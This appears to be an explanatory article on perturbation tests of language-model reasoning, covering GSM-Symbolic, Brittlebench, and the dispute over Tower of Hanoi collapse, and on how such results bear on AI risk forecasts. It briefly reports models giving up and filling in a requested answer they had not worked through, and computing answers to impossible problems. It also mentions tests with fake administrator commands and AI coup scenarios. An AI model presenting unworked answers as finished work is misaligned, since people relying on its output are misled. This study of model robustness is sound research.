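# How Much Brittle Reasoning Results Should Move AI Risk Forecasts

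## What is a brittle reasoning result, and why would it bear on AI risk?

A brittle reasoning result is a finding that an artificial intelligence (AI) model solves a problem in one form but fails on a variant that the same ability should cover. Most such findings concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to continue text by training on large amounts of writing, and they now also do mathematics, write software and carry out long tasks on computers. Researchers look for brittleness with perturbation tests, which alter problems a model can solve and check whether it still solves them. The results interest people who forecast AI's dangers because a model that can solve only familiar problems is probably further from doing the things they worry about, though how much further, if at all, is disputed.

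A school arithmetic problem illustrates the idea. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Three altered versions of the problem follow.

- The story stays the same, except for a remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small. The answer is still 190.
- On Sunday Oliver picks half of his total for the three days. Doubling Friday's number no longer helps. Friday and Saturday make up the other half, so the total is 204.
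- Oliver carries on until Tuesday, and from Sunday onwards he picks twice what he picked two days earlier. The arithmetic is of the same sort, but there is more of it, and the total is 482.

The remark about small fruit comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple; the other two versions are illustrations. Small kiwis still count towards the total, but two models of the time, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The mistake counts as brittle because the added remark calls for no mathematics beyond the original sum.

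### Four kinds of alteration

The small-kiwi remark is a meaning-preserving change, one that leaves the problem and its correct answer the same. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) makes about the mildest changes possible. It renames the characters in 341 school problems and reformats the numbers in another 336, so that "$5" becomes "5 dollars". It counts a "flip" whenever a model gets the original right and the variant wrong. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sorts meaning-preserving changes into six families. Three affect the problem's surface (its wording, input quality and layout), two affect the surrounding text, and one adds conflicting instructions to the task. Every variant must keep the original numbers and answer.

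Brittle reasoning results can involve much larger changes to a problem than typos. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) transforms the text of a problem by a fixed rule and tells the model how to decode it. The problem is logically unchanged, but having to decode it first arguably makes the task harder.

Other alterations require a different solution. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "simple" perturbations, which leave the original method working, from "hard" ones, which change only a few words but make that method fail. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit side by side. There are 120 possible trios and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability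 that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then be the one in the middle, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sometimes treated the new problem as the old one and gave 1/12.

Many hard perturbations also make the problem more difficult, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that a model's reasoning is brittle. Stronger evidence is that the model answers the original problem instead of the changed one. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes an extreme case in its list of perturbations: a variant with no answer, which requires the model to detect that the method it would normally use doesn't work.

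A longer instance of a problem uses the same method but takes more reasoning, though not necessarily more words. Mirzadeh and colleagues start with a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a clause that drops the price to $0.30 from the 25th minute brings the bill to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) do something similar with geometry in *OMEGA*. They train a model to count the rectangles that fit inside an octagon, then test it on a twelve-sided figure.

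The last kind moves the problem into an unfamiliar domain. It aims to test a model out-of-distribution, meaning on material unlike what it learned from. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) shows how precise this can be when researchers control the training data. Its tasks are operations on short strings of letters. One turns APPL into NCCY by moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and another turns NCCY into CCYN by moving the first letter to the end. A test can then use the same operations as training, familiar operations in a new combination, a combination that is partly new, or only new operations. Tests between these extremes matter too. Sun and colleagues, for instance, train models separately on finding common factors of whole numbers and on finding the roots of polynomials, then ask for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

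Nobody outside the developer can draw these boundaries with confidence for a commercial model, because its training data includes a large share of everything people have written. A puzzle that looks unusual to its author may have similar puzzles in that data.

### What else can move a score

People arguing about what a perturbation test found often refer to reasoning models and tools. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before it answers. Tools are programs that a model can call while it works, such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter.

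Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It inflates the score on the original problems, so part of the drop on a fresh variant is just the loss of that inflation. Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics, and generated 50 new versions of each. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the originals was towards the high end of the scores on the new sets, and they offer contamination as one explanation. Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?* that, besides memorising answers, a model that has seen example problems can pick up the statistical patterns of a test and score better on it without reasoning any better.

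Elicitation is the prompting, tools, time and attempts that testers use to draw out what a model can do. It can raise or lower a score. Huang and colleagues banned tools because a short program can easily solve many of their problems by trying every possibility. The ban makes sense for studying unaided reasoning, but it is a poor way to find out what a model can do with a computer. The number of attempts also matters. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet the hard round-table question 20 times, it was right half the time, so a single attempt could have suggested either that the model can solve the problem or that it can't.

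### Timelines and risk forecasts

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. A risk forecast is the probability that AI causes a stated harm by a stated date. In conversation, people conflate the two and often use "short timelines" to mean "worried". Neither means much without a specified event and date.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* gives both a date and an event, at least roughly. It calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI systems will be able to do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a series of posts by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match the great majority of people at most kinds of mental work. It gives an 80% chance that language models will get there if progress continues as expected. The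 event is reasonably clear, but the estimate has no date, so reaching any particular year without AGI would not count against it. Risk forecasts more often have the opposite fault. For example, "AI will be catastrophic by 2040" has a date but no event that a referee could recognise.

With both filled in, the relation between the two quantities is simple. Take AGI in the sense just given, some definite harm, and the year 2040 as an illustration:

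P(harm by 2040) = P(AGI by 2040) × P(harm by 2040, given AGI by then) + P(no AGI by 2040) × P(harm by 2040, given no AGI by then)

A brittle result that makes AGI by 2040 less probable shifts weight from the left-hand product to the right-hand one. If it leaves the two conditional probabilities unchanged and they are close together, the risk forecast hardly changes.

### The argument from lack of generality to longer timelines

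*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post by eggsyntax from 24 June 2024, gives the clearest explanation of why brittle reasoning results would bear on AI risk. A crux is a point on which a larger disagreement depends. In this disagreement, Aschenbrenner expected further scaling (more computing power and more data) to bring existing systems to human level. François Chollet, who designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC, held that language models only match new problems against the vast number they have already seen, and that scaling would never turn them into AI researchers.

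The post defines general reasoning as the ability "to think carefully and precisely, step by step" and the ability "to apply that sort of thinking in novel situations". Longer versions of a problem mainly test the first ability, and unfamiliar domains mainly test the second. A model could have either ability without the other. People don't fully meet the definition either. The post notes that seven-dimensional noughts and crosses has simple rules, but almost nobody could play it in their head without long training or some kind of aid. The tasks that seem like fair tests of general intelligence tend to be ones that people already find natural.

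The models of 2024 handled plenty of mathematics, science and programming, yet failed badly at some planning problems that people find fairly easy, such as rearranging coloured blocks. When researchers restated the block problems in unfamiliar vocabulary, performance dropped to almost nothing. Perhaps, then, the models had succeeded by extending examples in their training data and could not reason generally. If that is right, and if scaling does not fix it over at least the next couple of orders of magnitude and tools do not adequately work around it, then, the post concludes, "we're at least one significant breakthrough away from dangerous AGI". It is hard to picture an AI system carrying out a coup if it cannot schedule a meeting. The later series page adds a second argument for the same conclusion, which is that many scenarios with short timelines rely on language models speeding up AI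 research, and research is full of new situations.

One can accept this conditional argument while rejecting its premise. That is now roughly eggsyntax's own position, which began to shift with *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), four months after the original post. The premise is also demanding. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes failures intrinsic to how the models are built, limitations in particular fields, and robustness issues, where performance varies across minor variations. A perturbation test detects robustness issues, but the argument requires them to be symptoms of an intrinsic failure that more training, scale and tools would not remove within the forecast period.

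The chain from a failed test to a lower risk forecast has at least six links that can fail.

1. The failure may not show a missing ability. Some of the disguised block problems had one object "feast" another, and others replaced ordinary words with random strings of letters and digits. A footnote to eggsyntax's post concedes that a person would find the latter nearly incomprehensible.
2. Scaling may supply what is missing. The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had suggested that the trouble was plain unreliability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a task of 15 independent steps only 46% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 15 times). At 99% a step, it would finish 86% of the time, with no new kind of reasoning.
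3. Tools and scaffolding (software that calls a model repeatedly and manages its work) may get round the gap. By June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had already got very good results on ARC by pairing GPT-4o with the programming language Python. Against that, early attempts to build independent agents out of language models had disappointed, and calling a tool might prove too slow for some uses.
4. The breakthrough may come soon. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, grants for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, and denies that AGI must therefore be far off. By his reckoning there is a 25% chance of another advance as big as the language model within about three years.
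5. The danger may not depend on general reasoning. The image of a coup assumes an AI system that plots and acts by itself in situations nobody trained it for. Other harms, including those in which a person does the planning and a model supplies one skill, may ask for less.
6. A later arrival may not be a safer one. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects real AGI to come from a paradigm that nobody has yet discovered, built on a fairly simple core of intelligence, and considers the implications for oversight, testing and governance terrifying. Someone who shares that view can agree with every sceptical word about language models and come away no less alarmed.

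## What do perturbation tests find in current models?

The models of 2026 still fail some perturbation tests, but mostly not the ones that made the subject famous. Changing the names and numbers in school problems lowered one small commercial model's score by about a point. Misspelled words lowered stronger models' scores by more, and some of these models do poorly when they have to unscramble the text before solving the problem. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, generally do worse.

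### How GSM-Symbolic works

Mirzadeh and colleagues made their templates from school math problems. An annotator marks the names and numbers in a problem as variables, gives each variable a range of values, and adds conditions, most often that a division must give a whole number. A program then chooses values to make 50 versions of each of the 100 templates. All versions of a template need the same solution steps, and each of the 50 test sets contains one version of every template. The numbers stay close in size to the originals so that the problems test reasoning rather than long multiplication.

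A faulty problem looks exactly like a model failure, so much of the work goes into checking the problems. The researchers confirmed that putting the original numbers back into each template gave the original answer. They read ten samples from every template. After running the models, they rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

The model sees eight worked examples, writes out its steps and gives a number, which a program checks against the correct answer. Each model gets 50 scores instead of one. The best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, and about 15 points apart for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding clauses that required extra steps lowered the average score and widened the spread.

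Adding sentences that looked relevant but weren't, like the remark about small kiwis, had the largest effect, cutting accuracy by up to 65%. Showing the models worked examples with similar distractions did not solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data" and do not reason logically. But their results varied more across models than this conclusion suggests. For GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, the drop in accuracy from the original problems to the new versions was negligible.

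### Telling a drop from noise

A score on 100 questions is a rough measurement. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. The standard error of its score is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 4 points, which is roughly how far luck alone would typically move the score from 80%. Across 50 sets of 100 questions, the best and worst scores would usually be about 18 points apart, or somewhat less if some questions were much easier than others.

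Gaps of 12 or 15 points between sets are no bigger than chance would produce in a model that gets a fifth of these questions wrong. The spread also adds little information beyond the average, because a model that had mastered all 100 templates would show no gap and would average 100%.

The drop from the original problems to the new versions is better evidence, but all 25 models were tested on the same 100 originals. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers than the new versions, every model would score higher on them, and "21 of 25 models" would amount to far fewer than 21 independent results.

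Pairing each original problem with its variant gives a more precise test. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap commercial model, on 1,000 such pairs from GSM-Symbolic. When the model reasoned in ordinary language, it scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the variants, a drop of 1.3 points that could be due to chance.

1. Treat the two scores as separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.7 points, so the drop is a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive but weak.
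2. Now use the pairs. In 977 of them the model was right both times or wrong both times, and these pairs give no reason to think the variants harder. In 18 pairs the model got the original right and the variant wrong, and in 5 it was the other way round. If the alteration made no difference, each of those 23 changes would be a coin toss. A split at least as lopsided as 18 to 5, in either direction, has a probability of about 1%.
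3. Then ask whether the 23 changes are really separate events. A thousand pairs drawn from 100 templates means about ten pairs per template, and a model that misreads one version of a template is likely to misread others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 18 failures came from five templates and the 5 improvements from two more. A split of five to two, or a more lopsided one, turns up about 45% of the time by chance.

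Clustering of this sort did occur. When Kutakh had the model write a program for each problem instead, 31 variants broke. On one template, about corn and cannoli, that method failed 9 of the 11 variants after the model had solved the original almost every time. A single awkward template therefore accounts for much of the damage. (The program-writing result is interesting in its own right. Code did not make the model more robust, perhaps because the arithmetic was already easy for it and a program faithfully executes a misreading.)

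### Changed numbers, stray remarks and changed methods

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers in problems and found drops much larger than about a point, in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B) lost between 12 and 26 points on altered GSM8K problems. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular problems, most scores stayed near or above 98%.

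Their method replaces the human annotator with a language model. Suppose a problem says that Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The system extracts the formula (April's sales plus April's sales divided by 2), chooses new values such as 30 and 5, and recomputes the answer as 36. It then has to edit the text so that "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many", because writing "5 clips" there would produce a different problem.

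Automation makes the test easy to extend, but it also introduces another possible explanation for the results. A long GSM8K problem may mention the same quantity several times in different words, and if one mention is missed, the question no longer matches its recorded answer. Short problems have fewer places for this error, and the models did well on them. Barker and colleagues check for leftover phrases, but they describe the checks as practical filters, not as proof that the meaning survived. Selection probably also exaggerates the drop for GPT-OSS, because they altered only problems it had already solved. Its starting score was therefore 100% by construction, but it would probably have made some errors on a second attempt at the unaltered problems. The drops may still be real, since open-weight models may simply be worse at this. But a gap of ten times or more between two tests of changed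 numbers is a reason to read a sample of the failed problems before drawing a conclusion.

Adding irrelevant clauses has held up better as a way of making models fail. The Apple researchers never released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so Qu and Gomes (2026) built a new set in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three distracting clauses for each template, and a person chose one that was tempting but did not change the answer. They also wrote control sentences to identify what about the added sentence causes errors. The table gives accuracy over 5,000 problems per row, with the models reasoning step by step.

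| What the added sentence contains | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral filler without digits | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral filler with the distractor's number in it | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| A tempting but irrelevant remark | 78.0% | 55.6% |
| A relevant clause that needs one more step | 91.2% | 76.1% |

Extra length has almost no effect on accuracy. A stray number lowers it somewhat, and a stray number that seems to call for an operation lowers it much more. For both models, the irrelevant remark did more harm than a clause that made the problem longer to solve, which is hard to explain as ordinary difficulty. Qu and Gomes traced the errors to the part of Llama's processing that selects which operations to perform. When they doubled the output of 134 internal components there, the model solved 51% of the distracted problems it had previously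 failed, compared with 19% when they doubled the output of a similar number of randomly chosen components elsewhere.

Both of those models date from 2024. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* includes two somewhat newer models in its 4,473 tests, which start from the same 100 school problems. On the untouched problems, OpenAI's o4-mini had an accuracy of 0.98 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.94. With irrelevant sentences added, they scored 0.97 and 0.95 on a scale that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.68. These results aren't enough to conclude that distraction is a solved problem, because the added sentences only had to be irrelevant and on topic, while Qu and Gomes chose tempting ones.

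Huang and colleagues made simple and hard perturbations of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. On the hard versions, where the original method no longer works, o1-mini scored 16.5 percentage points lower than on the originals (46 problems), and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower (36 problems). These losses are too large to be due to luck, but some of the loss must be due to harder mathematics. Both models are from late 2024.

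### Does robustness come with mastery?

Most of these studies treat robustness as a property of a model. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends mainly on the combination of model and task. Once a model has mastered a task, they say, changes in wording no longer affect its performance.

One study tested nine open-weight models on six sets of questions, from judging whether a film review is favourable (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). It drew 100 questions from each set and asked every model each question in 24 ways, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of noise and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. This produced 129,600 answers.

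The main measure is consistency. A model is consistent on a question only if all 24 of its answers agree, and its consistency on a dataset is the share of questions that meet this standard. The answers need not be right, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times counts as consistent, while one that gives 23 right answers and one wrong answer does not.

High accuracy produces some consistency automatically, so the researchers compared their results with a random baseline. The baseline assumes that a model's chance of success on each of the 24 versions equals its overall accuracy, independently of the others. At 97% accuracy, a model would get all 24 right 48% of the time (0.97^24). At 90% accuracy, this falls to 8%, and below about 80% it is practically zero.

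Real models were far more consistent than the baseline. On the film reviews, they were 95% to 97% accurate and 81% to 94% consistent, while the baseline consistency would be 33% to 54%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, their consistency was 63 points above the baseline on average. Their mistakes must therefore recur on particular questions rather than fall randomly across all of them.

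Ashury-Tahan and colleagues then plotted consistency against accuracy for every pairing of model and dataset. A straight line with a slope of 1.05 explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, so a model's accuracy on a task predicts quite closely how often rewording will change its answers.

If that holds generally, brittleness on a half-mastered task is mostly a sign of incomplete mastery and should fade as scores rise. The number needs careful interpretation, though, because average accuracy ran from 97% on the film reviews to 45% on graduate science, so a large part of the variance is between easy and hard datasets. Models with similar accuracy can still differ substantially in consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78% of questions and the other on 56%.

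The link between performance and robustness can also fail among the weakest models. In a second check, which used existing results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, the correlation between the two was 0.91. Yet on FinQA, the financial part of ToRR, Llama 3.1 8B had the best robustness score of the fourteen models while getting only 4% of the answers right. ToRR measures robustness by how much a model's score changes between versions of a question, so a model that scores zero on every version counts as robust.

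Two limits matter most for forecasting. First, the new experiments exclude closed models (those available only through their developer's service) because of the cost, though ToRR includes some from 2024. Second, every change preserves the meaning, so the result doesn't show how models handle changes that require a new method. The models also had to answer immediately, without working through the problem in writing.

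*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that robustness is a separate dimension which average performance cannot reveal. The researchers, mostly at Meta, altered eight standard benchmarks and ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models on them. A single alteration changed the ranking of the open-weight models in 63% of cases. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the variance in each model's right and wrong answers for most open-weight models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The rest of the variance came from some questions being harder than others.

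Wording can account for half the variance in a model's results even when it affects few answers. Suppose a model always solves 96 questions out of 100 and solves each of the other four in half of its versions, so it is 98% accurate. The total variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, and the part due to wording is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 51% of the total. Romanou and colleagues see a similar pattern in their data, where the share due to wording is highest on benchmarks that many models have nearly mastered. They ran each version only once, so their measured share also includes any randomness in the model's output and is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

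Differences in the alterations probably explain more of the disagreement. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that the choice of alteration hardly mattered, but none of their alterations damaged a word. Their noise consisted of tabs in place of spaces and random strings before and after the question. *Brittlebench* includes typos, missing words, and words split apart or run together, and strong models handle these changes worst.

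### What still hurts frontier models

The next table shows how many percentage points four of the models in *Brittlebench* lost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each number is the loss under the worst alteration of its type, so it is higher than a typical loss and includes some chance variation as well as brittleness.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen-32b | Llama3.1-8b |
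|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to words or their spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Symbols or blank space around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added persona, emotion or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Blank space and stray symbols mainly hurt the open-weight models, especially the smallest one, while damaged words hurt all the models by similar amounts. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which is common in large evaluations because it saves money, so its results understate what it can do. Writing out the reasoning helped Claude less than one might expect, reducing its average loss on the three most harmful kinds of word damage from 2.8 points to 2.4.

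Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. They misspelled a tenth of the words, either by replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or by swapping two letters ("meltde"). Replacing letters lowered the model's average score on four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. Swapping letters lowered the score by 5.0 points without reasoning and 8.7 points with it.

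They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. With 100 questions per benchmark, the sample is small for that claim. If we treat the scores as separate samples, each wrong-key drop has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so both drops are clearly real. The difference between them is 5.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so chance could easily produce it. A question-by-question comparison, like the one for Claude Haiku, could settle whether the difference is real.

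A typo that no reader would stumble over can matter a lot to a language model because the model processes tokens, which are common chunks of text, rather than letters. A misspelling breaks a familiar word into chunks the model has rarely seen together. Inserting "um" or "you know" adds tokens but breaks no words, and it did almost no harm to the open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues studied in detail. Scrambling the part of a problem that the solution depends on lowered those models' scores by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for scrambling an irrelevant sentence of equal length.

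Some of these typos change the meaning of the problem. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, turns it into 84, which changes the correct answer without any sign of an error. When a swap fell within a number in a GSM8K problem, the open-weight models went from right to wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise. Scoring against the original answer penalises a model that correctly solves the altered problem. This inflates the measured losses in arithmetic, but it cannot explain all the losses, because GPT-5.4 also lost accuracy on benchmarks of reading and common sense.

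Models' results differ more when the text needs decoding. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* applies 13 transformations to the 2024 and 2025 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Some replace words with their opposites and supply a key, some reverse the text or interleave two problems, and some lay the characters out in a grid. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by up to 54% for the open-weight models. Two of the open-weight models scored zero on the transformations that broke words into single characters.

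Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassify scrambled text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions. Whatever the cause, the score measures willingness to answer, not reasoning, and an average that mixes the two would mislead readers about what the model can do.

Two of the transformations write the problem back and forth across a grid, one along the rows and the other along the columns. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems written along the rows and 65% of those written along the columns. The mathematics is identical, so the difficulty must come from reading down the columns, which a few lines of code would do perfectly. The test also counts an answer as wrong if the model reaches its output limit first, and decoding character by character can use up much of that limit.

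Another experiment used ordinary problems that needed no decoding. The model got several unrelated problems in one prompt, and only its answer to the last one counted. Every open-weight model tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem that came after others than on the same problem alone. The commercial models held up better. The researchers attribute the decline to the models still giving some attention to their work on earlier problems after it has stopped being useful. This weakness is probably more relevant to long tasks than difficulty reading text backwards.

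*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* found that contradictory instructions and impossible questions also caused problems, though it tested older and smaller models than the ones above. The contradictions ranged from mild hints that suggested the wrong operation to fake commands from an administrator. At the strongest level, even o4-mini fell below 80% of its normal accuracy. It is debatable whether obeying such a command is a failure of reasoning, since the model also has to decide whose instructions to follow.

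The models' failures on impossible questions, such as (to invent an example) one about a farmer who sells 30 of his 20 sheep, are harder to excuse. All four models noticed missing information more than 90% of the time, but the three commercial models objected to impossible premises in only 7% or 8% of cases and otherwise calculated an answer. The prompt asked for a final number, which must have encouraged them, but Microsoft's phi4-mini, the weakest of the four at arithmetic, still objected 47% of the time.

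## Does a failed test show a missing ability?

A failed test does not by itself show a missing ability. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the answer is too long to write out, because it stops early, because one slip spoils hundreds of correct steps, or because the problem has no solution. All of these explanations came up in the argument over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, which reported that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once a puzzle gets big enough. Critics replied within days. Both the study and the best-known reply contained mistakes, and later experiments have explained much, but not all, of what happened.

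### Four puzzles and a collapse

The team, which included several of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic, wanted problems they could gradually make longer without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles and wrote a simulator for each to check every move. The sizes in the last column are approximate because the models differed.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy reached about zero |
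|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves | 8 or 9 discs (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, moving only forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
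| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a set order | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | By 30 blocks |

The researchers tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's output. They also tested ordinary versions of Claude and DeepSeek, which answer without long reasoning. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A single illegal move counted as failure. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored zero on the largest ones.

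The models' reasoning also grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but it began to shrink near the point of collapse, although the models had plenty of their token allowance left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of "a fundamental scaling limitation" in how such models think.

In a further experiment, the researchers put a solution procedure in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Following a procedure ought to be easier than inventing one, but the Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence of a missing ability than that suggests, because the procedure tells the model to try each possible move in turn and back out of dead ends, which leaves nearly all of the work to do. The Hanoi procedure does specify the solution, but recursively: moving eight discs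 requires first moving seven, which requires first moving six. Anyone following it by hand has to remember which of these nested steps are unfinished.

### Running out of room, or giving up

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), is a short comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. It argued that long solutions would not fit within the models' output limits. Its original calculation assumed that a model lists the whole solution so far at every step of its reasoning, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven discs. Readers pointed out that on large towers models go straight to the final list of moves. That takes about 10 tokens a move, so eight discs need roughly 2,600 tokens and twelve need 41,000. The list exceeds the limit only at thirteen discs or more.

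Lawsen corrected the comment and also fixed a mismatch between the text, which gave 5 tokens a move, and the formulas, which used 10. With the corrected figures, output limits can explain failures on the largest towers but not a collapse at eight or nine discs. The Apple team has since dropped towers of more than twelve discs. They add that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight discs.

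Lawsen's other claim, that models often stop before they have to, has held up much better. One model wrote, partway through a Hanoi puzzle, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The AI researcher Lawrence Chan reran the Hanoi task and found that with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the full solution needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then fill in the requested list with a wrong answer it had not worked through. A model that behaves like this will write less on bigger puzzles even if it has no deep limit on its thinking.

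*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how many failures come from models giving up. The study gave six models towers of up to twelve discs, and a panel of language models separated failures where the model abandoned the task, citing a lack of room, from those where it tried and got the answer wrong. Giving up accounted for 73% of failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 66% by DeepSeek-R1, 42% by Kimi K2 Thinking, 20% by o4-mini, 11% by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

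The two models that the Apple study examined most closely were also the two that gave up most often. Their zeros on large towers reflect what they would attempt more than what they could do. But most of the other four models' failures were real attempts that went wrong, and a model that gave up might well have failed anyway.

Giving up also looks like a habit that training can change. When Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model further on correct solutions that contained no such remarks, the behaviour fell by more than half. Accuracy rose more than when they trained it on all the correct solutions, which suggests that the habit had been causing some of the model's wrong answers.

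Researchers can test whether output length explains the failures by asking a model for a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, starting each request from the position where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four discs, often moving discs back and forth legally without making progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make one move per tool call and see the result, but this did not delay the collapse either.

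These results are hard to explain by the work of writing out a long answer. The tests do change the task somewhat, because a model starting partway through a solution has to work out the next move, while a model writing one long answer can continue a pattern. Still, the Apple team has a real finding about the models of 2025.

### The boat that may have been too small

Six or more pairs of actors and agents cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three people. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the general rule that n pairs can cross in a boat for k people if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. A boat for two is therefore enough for up to three pairs, and a boat for three is enough for up to five. The main text of the Apple study gives a capacity of three for every puzzle with more than three pairs, and the original tests included puzzles with more than five. If the tests used that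 capacity, the researchers marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles.

Some readers disagreed because a line in the first version's appendix seemed to limit the three-person boat to puzzles of up to five pairs, so the largest puzzles might have had a bigger boat. The Apple team's reply does not settle which boat they used. They wrote that puzzles with six or more pairs require a boat of four, which makes them a different kind of puzzle, and they removed those sizes from the revised study.

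The outcome of this dispute affects the main result less than its prominence suggests, because the models were already failing at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen wrote that models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but that cannot explain failures on a solvable one. The comment also quotes no transcript of a model recognising that a puzzle was impossible.

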